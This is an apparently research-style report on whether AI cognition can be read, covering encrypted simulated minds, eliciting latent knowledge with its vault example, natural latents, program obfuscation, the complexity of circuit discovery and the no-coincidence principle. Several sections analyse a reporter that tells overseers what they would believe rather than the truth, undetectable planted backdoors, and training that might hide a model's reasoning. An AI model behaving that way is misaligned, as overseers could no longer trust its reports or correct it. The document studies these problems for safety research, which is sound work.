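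Others may reject one of Taylor's steps. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious will reject digital minds from the start. Someone else may accept that ordinary simulations can be conscious but not encrypted ones, and must then explain why the encryption matters even when the key is beside the computer.

Aaronson speculates that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events into lasting, irreversible records. The encryption would not cover those events, so they would leak information about the mind. Under this condition, a simulation that kept everything encrypted would not be conscious.

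### One ciphertext, two experiences

Ambiguous encryption, in which one ciphertext has several sensible decryptions, provides an argument that conscious experience cannot be simulated. For example, if a one-time pad shifts each letter along the alphabet, the ciphertext QXPT decrypts to WARM with the pad UXYH and to COLD with the pad OJEQ. Suppose that one key turned the record of an encrypted simulation into a pleasant day, and another turned the same record into a painful one. Nothing in the computer would make either key the correct one. But an experience has a definite character, however anyone later decrypts the record. So running the program cannot determine the experience, and if encryption makes no difference to consciousness, running an ordinary simulation cannot determine it either.

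*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent" description, which needs an experiencing agent to divide continuous physics into meaningful states. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) instead argues that any computation relevant to consciousness must be an intrinsic property of the physical system. On that view, the location of the key cannot matter, but one would still have to show that encryption preserves the property.

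The argument from ambiguity works best when the key is as long as the message. A one-time pad can turn QXPT into any four-letter word, so the word comes from the choice of pad. Short keys allow far fewer decryptions. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in ordinary English it carries only about 1.5, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy. By Shannon's reasoning, a 128-bit key usually allows only one sensible decryption once the text is longer than about 128/3.2 = 40 letters, and the record of a simulated day would be vastly longer than that.

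A designer could still make two short keys reveal two different days, for example by running two encrypted simulations side by side. But the computer would then be carrying out both simulations, which suggests that there are two minds rather than none.

A smaller ambiguity is harder to remove. Suppose an electronic gate outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means 1 and "or" if high means 0, so the key to interpreting it is a single bit. Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on how a system's states cause one another, can reply that swapping the labels does not change what causes what. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a mind depends on which logical function each gate computes.

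### A rule for both cases

Aaronson's reply to the waterfall argument requires an efficient way to read the answers. If the reader may start only with the physical state, the encrypted mind also fails this requirement, because a bounded reader without the key gets no more help from an encrypted computer than from a waterfall. If readers who hold the key also count, the mind meets the requirement while the key exists but fails it once the key is gone. Taylor's argument makes that result hard to accept.

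A looser rule would require only that reading be efficient once a key is given. Without further limits, the waterfall would qualify again, because the list of labels can serve as the key. For a thousand positions with a thousand different labels, the list needs log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,500, and finding a move takes one look-up.

The rule can exclude such keys if it requires the key to be short and to work for every input, including inputs nobody considered when choosing it. The rule also needs Aaronson's condition that the reader be too weak to perform the computation alone. A list of labels fails because it grows with the number of positions. A key containing a chess engine is short, but it lets the reader play without the waterfall.

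The encrypted mind meets all these conditions. One key decrypts every step, including the mind's responses to events that nobody foresaw. Decryption is far simpler than simulating a brain, and Gentry's method requires it to be simple enough for the computer to run on encrypted numbers. In the example with 101, it takes one division and an odd-or-even check. A reader who had the key but not the encrypted computer would have to run the simulation from the beginning.

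The criterion "efficient once a short key is given" separates the two cases, although it relies on Aaronson's unproved conjecture about waterfalls. It also drops the requirement that a real pattern have an actual observer, since the key only has to exist mathematically. This is consistent with Dennett's definition but not with his betting test.

The rule concerns which computations take place, so someone who thinks that no computation is conscious could accept it. In the 2011 essay, Aaronson considers, without taking a position, whether efficiency might also determine what is conscious. On that proposal, a compact program that passed for human would be sentient, but a look-up table too large to fit in the observable universe would not be, even if it gave the same answers.

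An inspector also could not use the rule to search for hidden minds. Homomorphic encryption normally hides the data but not the program, so an inspector might recognise a brain simulation but be unable to read its thoughts. But the owner could encrypt the program too, by treating it as data for a general-purpose program. A simulated mind, a company's payroll and a long series of pointless sums would then look alike to the inspector if they had the same size and running time.

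## Can human concepts always be located in an AI's model of the world?

An AI system's model of the world can be hard to read even if nobody has encrypted it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system predicts well, but it doesn't label the ones that relate to diamonds, people or locks. To get the system to guard a diamond, or to report whether the diamond is still there, people have to find what in the model corresponds to a diamond. Ontology identification is the task of finding what corresponds to a human concept in a world model built from unfamiliar concepts.

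### A goal whose terms disappear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, illustrates the problem by imagining an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky also gives the agent vast computing power, so the only difficulty is specifying what it should make.

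Suppose the programmers write this definition for a model whose basic objects are atoms, each labeled with its element. The agent then discovers that a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons predicts its experiments better. Nothing in the new model is labeled "carbon", so the definition no longer refers to anything. A chemist would look for nuclei with six protons. But the agent might settle on nuclei with six protons and six neutrons, which account for about 99% of natural carbon, and treat the rest as worthless.

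Forbidding the agent to change its model of physics would not help. If it could consider only models in which carbon atoms have no smaller parts, its best explanation of the nuclear experiments might be that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating its laboratory. It would then try to make diamond outside the supposed simulation.

Peter de Blanc called this kind of event an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He proposed looking for maps between the states of the old and new models that make the two behave as similarly as possible, then using those maps to translate the goal into the new model. For example, an agent that thought a corridor had four squares might learn that it has eight narrower ones. If the agent's goal was to be on the leftmost square, a good map would change the goal to being on either of the two leftmost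 of the eight.

A map like this can be written as a table when there are eight states. A model with 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A map for that model would have to be a short rule, which somebody would have to find.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get this kind of translation from a trained AI system. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the study, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

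One example is a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs them. A part of the system called the predictor takes the camera's recent pictures and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Adding more cameras would help only until the system found actions that made the video from every camera look good.

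To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

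They describe two reporters that this training could produce. They imagine that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on certain others. The first reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's variables from the predictor's. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator can find the diamond by checking each point. The second reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

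Both reporters are right about every simple scene. They disagree when a plan fakes the camera's view so well that a person would notice nothing. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

More examples of the same kind cannot distinguish the two reporters, because the reporters always agree on scenes from the same source as the examples. The accuracy guarantees of learning theory don't help, because they cover only those scenes.

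Christiano and colleagues look for better examples. A trusted person could operate the vault, secretly exploit one of, say, a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and then label the scene correctly even if an observer never thought of that weakness. But a reporter that simulated an observer who checks all hundred would also label the scene correctly, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

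AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but building assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor. A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the model of the world that would let people predict best. But that model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. People could then use it to predict the video but not to label what happened in the vault, so they would still face the problem of ontology identification.

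People might still be able to make sense of the model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating us. Discovering that code on our own might take tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running simulation might take only a few years, because the right correspondence could be obvious once we saw it. They want a procedure that recognises the right correspondence for any model.

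### What the translator costs

Even if an honest translator exists, training may instead produce a simulator that is smaller or faster. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training favor the translator.

One idea is to penalise complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The penalty favours the translator when the predictor is small. But as predictors grow, the human model stays the same size while the translator's definitions can become more complex. Counting the people in a room takes a more elaborate definition if the predictor's variables describe molecules rather than solid bodies, and a still more elaborate one if they describe atoms or fields. The report finds "no obvious upper bound" on the translator's complexity, though it adds that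 the physics example cannot continue for ever because the physical world has finite complexity.

Penalising computing time runs into a similar problem. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and answering a question requires checking each one, a translator that checked a billion a second would need almost three hours. Unlike the simulator, the translator can reuse the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues require only that the system with the reporter take about as much computing to train and run as the original system, so if the predictor uses a lot of computing, the translator can use a fair amount too. They worry that the simulator may need even less computing than the translator.

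The simulator would be slow if it had to solve hard problems that the predictor had already solved. There are many such problems, and Christiano and colleagues give the extreme case of inferring a message from its ciphertext. But if the predictor can't decrypt the message either, the translator has nothing to reuse, and both reporters fail. A time penalty would work only if the training scenes contained enough problems whose solutions the translator could look up. The report leaves open whether anyone can build such a set of scenes.

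Another proposal is to reward reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the finished video. But a dishonest reporter can be faster than the translator. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still take it. A reporter that stops once it knows either what people will believe or what happens to the diamond will finish before the honest one, and will give the wrong answer if the robber steals the diamond.

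A more hopeful proposal is to compare answers across many related scenes. For instance, if tampering is obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first looks suspicious. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across an exponentially large number of scenes, while an honest one could just look up the facts, so honesty would take less computation. But the computation needed to look consistent may depend mostly on the human model, in which case honesty would again take more computation if the predictor were large enough. Christiano and colleagues say this objection is far from conclusive.

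The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another penalty, which favors reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator can defeat it by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. When ordinary simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, so is this modified version.

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists for the worst case. The report leaves open whether ontology identification makes up half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth.

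### When a translation must exist

The vault example assumes that the human concept is some function of the predictor's variables. The earlier theorem about natural latents guarantees this under two conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the variable accounts for all the dependence between the parts of the world, and redundancy means that each part alone determines the variable.

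Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts, X₁ and X₂, and each has a variable that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's variable also meets the redundancy condition, it must be a function of Bob's.

When Bob's variable is held at a fixed value, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's variable can be computed from either one, and the two results always agree. Two independent results can always agree only if neither varies, just as two dice thrown separately can always match only if both are loaded to show the same number. So Bob's value determines Alice's.

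This argument uses the redundancy of Alice's variable but not its mediation, so it also applies to a human concept that summarises only some of what the two parts share. If several parts of the world each determine the concept, any variable that accounts for the dependence between them must also determine it.

The redundancy condition is also necessary. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines hers. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too. If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural latents, each is a function of the other.

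The results still hold when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tossed two thousand times in two batches. They ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

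### When nobody can carry it out

The disguised magnet example showed that such a function may be infeasible to compute. A simpler example shows that the difficulty can lie in only one direction. Suppose two screens always show the same number from 1 to 10. In Alice's model, someone picks a secret number s from 1 to 10, and both screens show the remainder when 2^s is divided by 11. In Bob's model, someone picks the displayed number y directly. The ten values of s give ten different remainders, so the two models make identical predictions.

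Alice's s meets both conditions exactly. It determines both screens, so they are independent given s, and either screen alone determines s. Bob's y meets the conditions in the same way. The theorem therefore guarantees a function from s to y and one from y to s.

With numbers this small, both functions fit in a table with ten rows. With a suitable 600-digit prime in place of 11 and a suitable base in place of 2, computing y from s still takes only a few thousand multiplications. But computing s from y means inverting the powers-and-remainders function, one of the candidate one-way functions described earlier. If it is one-way and Alice's concept is the parity of s on a random set of positions, then by the Goldreich-Levin theorem Bob can't feasibly guess the concept's value noticeably better than a coin flip would.

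Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss how much computing time a translation needs. In the example with the screens, all the errors in their conditions are zero, so a better approximation would not help. They do say that the theorem ensures translatability "in principle", and that agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. But that is the problem of finding the translation, and in the screens example Bob could know exactly what s means and still be unable to compute it.

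The proof suggests a practical version of the theorem with two more assumptions. Suppose Alice can quickly read her concept off X₁, and Bob's model can quickly generate a typical X₁ from the value of his variable. To translate, Bob generates an imaginary X₁ and Alice reads her concept off it. Every X₁ compatible with Bob's value gives the same reading, so the answer must be right.

Bob can easily generate an imaginary screen from y, but Alice can't read s from it without a key. People can recognise bicycles, dogs and diamonds by looking at them, so it is reasonable to assume that Alice can read X₁ for everyday concepts. The screen example is a good reason to add that assumption to the theorem, but it gives little reason to expect that AI systems will be unable to translate "dog".

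In the vault example, though, generating a picture and asking a person to read it is how the human simulator works. It gives the right answer as long as the picture and the contents of the vault each determine whether the diamond is there. Tampering breaks this redundancy, because the picture still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though the camera matched the vault every day before the theft.

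### What an honest reporter could tell us

In the 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano considers a model that has learned to predict what a person will say next. Its trainers can check those predictions by listening to her. The model may also represent her thoughts in detail, because this helps it predict her words, but nobody can check its answer to "What is she thinking?" in the same way. Christiano calls such information inaccessible. What an honest reporter could do about it depends on how the concept relates to the model's calculations.

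If the model computes the concept, a reporter only needs to look up the answer inside it. This would be true of the vault's predictor if one of its variables tracked whether the diamond had moved. A 40-bit address would be enough to pick out that variable among a trillion internal values. But someone has to find the address, and other values will match what people believe just as well on every scene people can check. An honest reporter could state the fact with almost no extra computation, so the whole difficulty is in training the reporter or verifying its answers.

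A model's state may instead determine whether a concept applies, even though the model never computes the answer. For example, a complete quantum-level simulation of the vault, which nobody could run on a real machine, would track the particles without using the idea of a diamond, yet its state would determine whether one was there. A reporter would need some extra computation to find out, such as checking how the carbon nuclei in a small region are arranged, but very little compared with simulating every particle at every moment.

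Christiano and colleagues expect an honest answer in cases like this. They imagine an AI whose model contains only constantly changing fields, and a person who asks it whether a chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no variable for a lasting object. It should still answer yes if the chair has stayed where it was, but not if someone has swapped it for a copy.

Here too, a translation can be easy to run but hard to find. Suppose a concept is the parity of a secret subset of the bits in the model's state. Anyone who knows the subset can compute the concept easily, but finding the subset from examples with some wrong labels is the noisy parity problem. So even if a model contains all the information needed to compute a concept, and a very small translator could extract it, there may be no feasible way to train that translator from labelled examples. There is no particular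 reason, however, to think that human concepts have this form inside trained models.

Finally, the concept may be hidden from the AI too. For example, a predictor that sees the first box's tape but not its seed can't work out the state of the lamp. An honest reporter should give a probability of one half. If the system recognises the tape as G's output, it could also explain that it would need the seed. With the disguised magnet, it might not notice that there was anything to explain. Training the reporter better can't produce an answer here. People would need the key, a faster algorithm or another source of evidence.

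Christiano and colleagues allow for such ignorance, because under their definition a reporter fails only if the system unambiguously "knows" that another answer would be better. They admit that they cannot define knowledge precisely, so they look for clear failures. It would be a clear failure, for example, if a system relied on the presence of a fake diamond to predict the camera's picture but reported that the real one was there.

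Christiano and colleagues also set aside questions whose terms don't fit the world well. Suppose people believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu, while an AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI could reasonably answer that miasma was present, because the word stands for whatever usually makes people at the same party fall ill together. If a poisoner had instead picked the victims from the guest list, the AI should answer that miasma was not the cause. The boundaries are fuzzy, and they would not count a failure on such questions as a clear counterexample to a method. They hope that people can stay safe with honest answers to plainer questions and leave the harder ones until they understand more.

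### How different will the concepts be?

Researchers disagree about how often the harder cases will arise. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he accepts and believes Yudkowsky rejects. He expects most human concepts to have faithful, fairly short translations into a powerful AI's internal language. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20% and says that if it is right, a 99% chance of catastrophe would seem reasonable to him.

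In the extreme version of that view, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the AI. Wentworth thinks a milder version is more realistic, in which the translation fits but is long, so people would need great precision to instil it. The difficulty in both versions is length, but the example with the screens adds another possibility, because the rule that takes y to s is short to state but takes far too long to carry out.

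Yudkowsky's reply under the post is less sweeping than the position Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is the concept "easy to understand". An AI that experiences nothing like effort might not have this category and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

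That example fits the subject of this report because how easy something is to understand depends on the learner's computing resources. Two learners with the same data but different computing limits would probably draw the boundary in different places. Yudkowsky regards both human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) as heavily reflective.

Another participant in the discussion objects that an AI has to predict people as well as electrons. People constantly act on their values and talk about them, so a model that represents those values explicitly should predict people more efficiently. This is a good reason to expect that some usable representation of human values will exist, though not, as the participant acknowledges, that the AI will share them.

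Yudkowsky also guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether training can make an AI pursue what its builders want. He doubts that present methods can do this reliably, even if the AI contains a reasonably short translation of what they want. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that his hopes rest on other methods.

Christiano's position is compatible with either forecast. He and his colleagues want a method that works however the AI thinks, so they need only show that a difficult case is possible. They consider a clean mismatch between two theories of physics unlikely. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which some of the AI's reasoning doesn't match anything people would recognise as an abstraction.

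### Evidence from trained models

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every function of what they see. Researchers also find many interpretable features inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works.

Several studies from 2025 support this view. In one, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the internal codes that different language models use for text. The translator learned to match the codes closely for many pairs of models, even though they gave it no examples of the same text in both codes. They used ordinary training, which would have failed if the codes had been related by anything like a one-way function. This is evidence only about models that learned from similar human writing.

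Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people more directly. They collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about which of three everyday objects was the odd one out, drawing on a set of 1,854 objects. From these judgements they derived 66 dimensions along which the models seemed to sort the objects. Many of these were easy to interpret, and the objects fell into clusters much like those in human judgements.

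Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with data from classic psychology studies of how people categorize things. The models grouped things into broad categories much as people do, but they captured less of the finer structure within a category, such as people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Shared training data could explain much of this agreement. Current models learn mostly from text and images that people made, so human categories are built into what the models are trained to predict. We cannot tell from these studies whether a system trained mainly on raw measurements from telescopes or particle detectors would form the same concepts. The studies also don't test the situation in the vault, where the system relies on facts that its overseers don't know.

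Yudkowsky expects an AI to share human concepts of everyday objects, so a stronger test of his view would compare how people and models apply "easy to understand" to problems that are hard for one but not the other.

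## Could an AI system's reasoning be fully visible and still unreadable?

The developer of an AI model can record everything the model computes, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the cells in a living brain. The model is a file of numbers called weights. It computes an answer by multiplying and adding, and the developer can save every intermediate result, or activation. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer for each word would produce a billion activations in writing a 1,000-word answer. The developer can also run the model again on the same input, change any one number, and see what happens.

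So no evidence is missing, unlike in the case of Caesar's hairs. If people can't tell how the model reached its answer, the obstacle is interpreting the numbers. Hidden cognition is reasoning by an AI system that its overseers cannot read from its outputs or internals. Asking a model to write out its reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because some kinds of training can make written reasoning harder to read or less informative about how the model reached its answer.

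### What a program's code can hide

Having all of a program's code may not be enough to find out what it computes. For example, a program might run the generator G on any 128-bit input and output 1 if the result matches a certain 1,024-bit tape, and 0 otherwise. The code is short and clear, but whether the program ever outputs 1 depends on whether the tape came from G, which no reader with bounded computing power can determine.

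A programmer can also make code unreadable on purpose with an obfuscator, a program that rewrites other programs so that they behave exactly as before but nobody can understand them. Ideally, the rewritten code would be a "virtual black box", meaning that a reader could feasibly learn nothing more from the code than from running the program on inputs of their choice.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues prove in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001) that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They start with two programs that share two secret strings, α and β, of 128 random bits each. The first program, C, outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. The second, D, takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

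Anyone who has code for both programs can feed C's code to D and get a 1. This works however garbled the code is, because D only has to run it. Someone who can only try inputs on the two programs will almost certainly never find α, so they can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. The code therefore reveals something that trying inputs does not.

Barak and colleagues extend this to single programs in the form of circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits for which anyone holding any working version of the code can quickly reconstruct the original. Someone who can only run the circuit, however, can't guess one particular bit of the original noticeably better than chance. No obfuscator can protect these circuits, even one with unlimited computing time.

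Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived, and it leaves open whether weaker kinds of obfuscation are possible. They proposed one called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose one circuit adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another computes n(n + 1)/2. A programmer pads the smaller circuit with useless gates until the sizes match. After obfuscation, a reader can still run either circuit and get the sum, but can't tell which method the programmer started with. This example is closer to the worry about AI systems than the virtual black box is, because people can already see a model's answers and want to know how it reached them.

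This definition is hard to meet efficiently, but an obfuscator with unlimited time could meet it easily by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Both adding circuits would then become the same circuit, which would remove the difference between their methods.

Jain, Lin and Sahai proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) that an efficient obfuscator of this kind exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four problems are hard enough. The first is learning with errors, and the second is a version of noisy parity that uses larger numbers. The third is distinguishing random bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. The fourth is related to inverting the powers-and-remainders function, and a large quantum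 computer could solve it.

Earlier constructions relied on assumptions that cryptographers invented for the purpose, and several of those turned out to be false. The four assumptions that Jain and colleagues use have longer histories and other applications. Known constructions are still far too slow for anything the size of a language model.

Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains some kinds of neural network can plant behaviour that no feasible inspection will detect. In both cases, someone deliberately hides something, whereas most developers of AI models would rather be able to read them.

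### Which questions about a network are feasible?

A network may be hard to interpret even if nobody has deliberately obscured it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the multi-layer perceptron, a simple network made of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before and applies a simple function to the total. Language models contain many networks of this kind, so the results apply to parts of them.

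Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside networks, often look for a small group of neurons that does a particular job. They also call this group a circuit, though it has no logic gates. Suppose we want to find 20 neurons in a network of 1,000 that would still give the same answer to a certain input if we switched off all the others. Checking a proposed group takes one run of the network. But there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small enough group is NP-complete. A fast method that always worked would therefore give us a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

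If the group has to match the whole network on every possible input, even checking a proposed group is hard. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, the group and the network might differ on only one of 2³⁰⁰ cases. The table lists the results for several questions.

| Question about a network | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to every example in one set and to none in another? | Polynomial time | Open |
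| Which group is enough for the behaviour, and which neuron can that group not do without? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Which group of at most u neurons is enough for the behaviour? | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| Which group of at most u neurons changes the output if we remove it? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
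| Which k or fewer neurons include a member of every group that is enough? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The class coNP is defined like NP, except that "no" answers, instead of "yes" answers, must be quick to check.

It is easy to find a group of neurons that is enough to produce the output and includes at least one essential neuron, because the group may be any size. We can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were on just before the change form such a group, and the last one we switched off is essential to it. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs. However, the group may contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing.

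Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing tools. One well-known method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes a component whenever doing so barely affects the network's behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits reliably. It is good at finding circuits with an essential neuron, but these can match the network on the inputs researchers tried and fail on others.

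Most of the hard questions remain infeasible even if approximate answers are acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation, such as allowing a circuit to exceed the smallest possible size by a fixed number of neurons or allowing a method to be wrong occasionally, and rule out all five under standard conjectures. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make these questions feasible either.

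Narrower questions can be feasible to answer. Checking whether an output stays the same no matter which of 20 chosen neurons are removed takes about a million runs, one for each subset, however large the rest of the network is. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete questions into the satisfiability problem, which existing software often solves well in practice.

Later work looks for more cases of this kind. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when one can efficiently explain the output of an ensemble, which combines several models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks automatic ways to find circuits with provable guarantees.

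All the hardness results concern the worst case. As random 3SAT showed, an NP-complete problem can be easy in nearly every case that people meet, so these results do not show that any particular trained network is unreadable. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce networks that are easier to interpret, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. That evidence comes mostly from the failures of existing tools, which may be the fault of the tools. An overseer also may not need the smallest circuit. A circuit with some useless neurons could be good enough to tell whether a model is lying.

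### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. A trained network is similar because it predicts far better than one with random weights. In 2025 Eric Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

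The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose logic gates can all run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes C and an advice string π as its inputs, such that:

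- for every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

A circuit that behaved randomly would have property P only by an extreme coincidence. If n = 10, about a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture rests on the idea that every circuit with property P has it for some reason, which can be given to V in a short advice string.

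V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Whether an input violates the property then depends only on its last 2n bits. There are 2ⁿ settings of those bits that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The expected number of settings that violate the property is therefore one, and the property holds by chance about 37% of the time. V must accept all the circuits where it does, and since V may have no way to distinguish them from the rest, it will probably accept some that lack the property too. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

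There is little direct evidence so far. Neyman reports that in the Center's experiments, the small circuits that had the property also had a very obvious structure that explained it. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for a subtle explanation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

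Hilton, replying to questions about the conjecture, explains that ordinary coincidences don't need a reason. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will happen by chance.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists and that V can check it. Finding the explanation may still be infeasible. For example, a prime factor is a short, easily checked explanation of why the 600-digit number on the card is not prime, but nobody who has only the card can feasibly find one. Similarly, someone might build a circuit with property P around a secret and then be able to explain the property to V immediately, while an inspector who had the entire circuit but not the secret could not.

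The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* therefore proposes a stronger principle, about explanations that people can find. Its practical aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the overall probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

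According to the principle, every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that takes about as much computing time. The explaining procedure uses the same random numbers as training and builds an explanation while the network is being trained. With that explanation, an algorithm should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same time. If explaining took exactly as long as training, developers would pay twice as much for computing, which the Center considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

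An explanation of a network's behavior may be easy to find but hard to check. Suppose training tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An explaining procedure with access to training can record this selection, but someone who sees only the finished network may have no way to confirm the record.

These explanations are meant for algorithms, and the Center expects that people may find them as incomprehensible as the network itself. Success would let researchers measure certain risks without reading the model's reasoning. In 2025 the Center believed it had a method for networks with random weights. It also had partial results for two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. These two-layer networks are still very far from a language model.

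### Would training hide a model's reasoning?

Training is a search with limited computation, so it can't readily find anything that no such search can find. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them a little in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. Given examples from the keypad box, for instance, it would almost certainly never arrive at a network that contained the secret key s. A network with half the key right would predict no better than one with none of it right, so no series of small improvements leads to s.

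This argument shows that training can't break a good cipher, but it leaves open whether training could produce one. Making a cipher is much easier than breaking one. The maker of the first box only had to toss 128 coins and run G. Training also uses random numbers, and a network could in principle scramble its intermediate results with a modest amount of computation.

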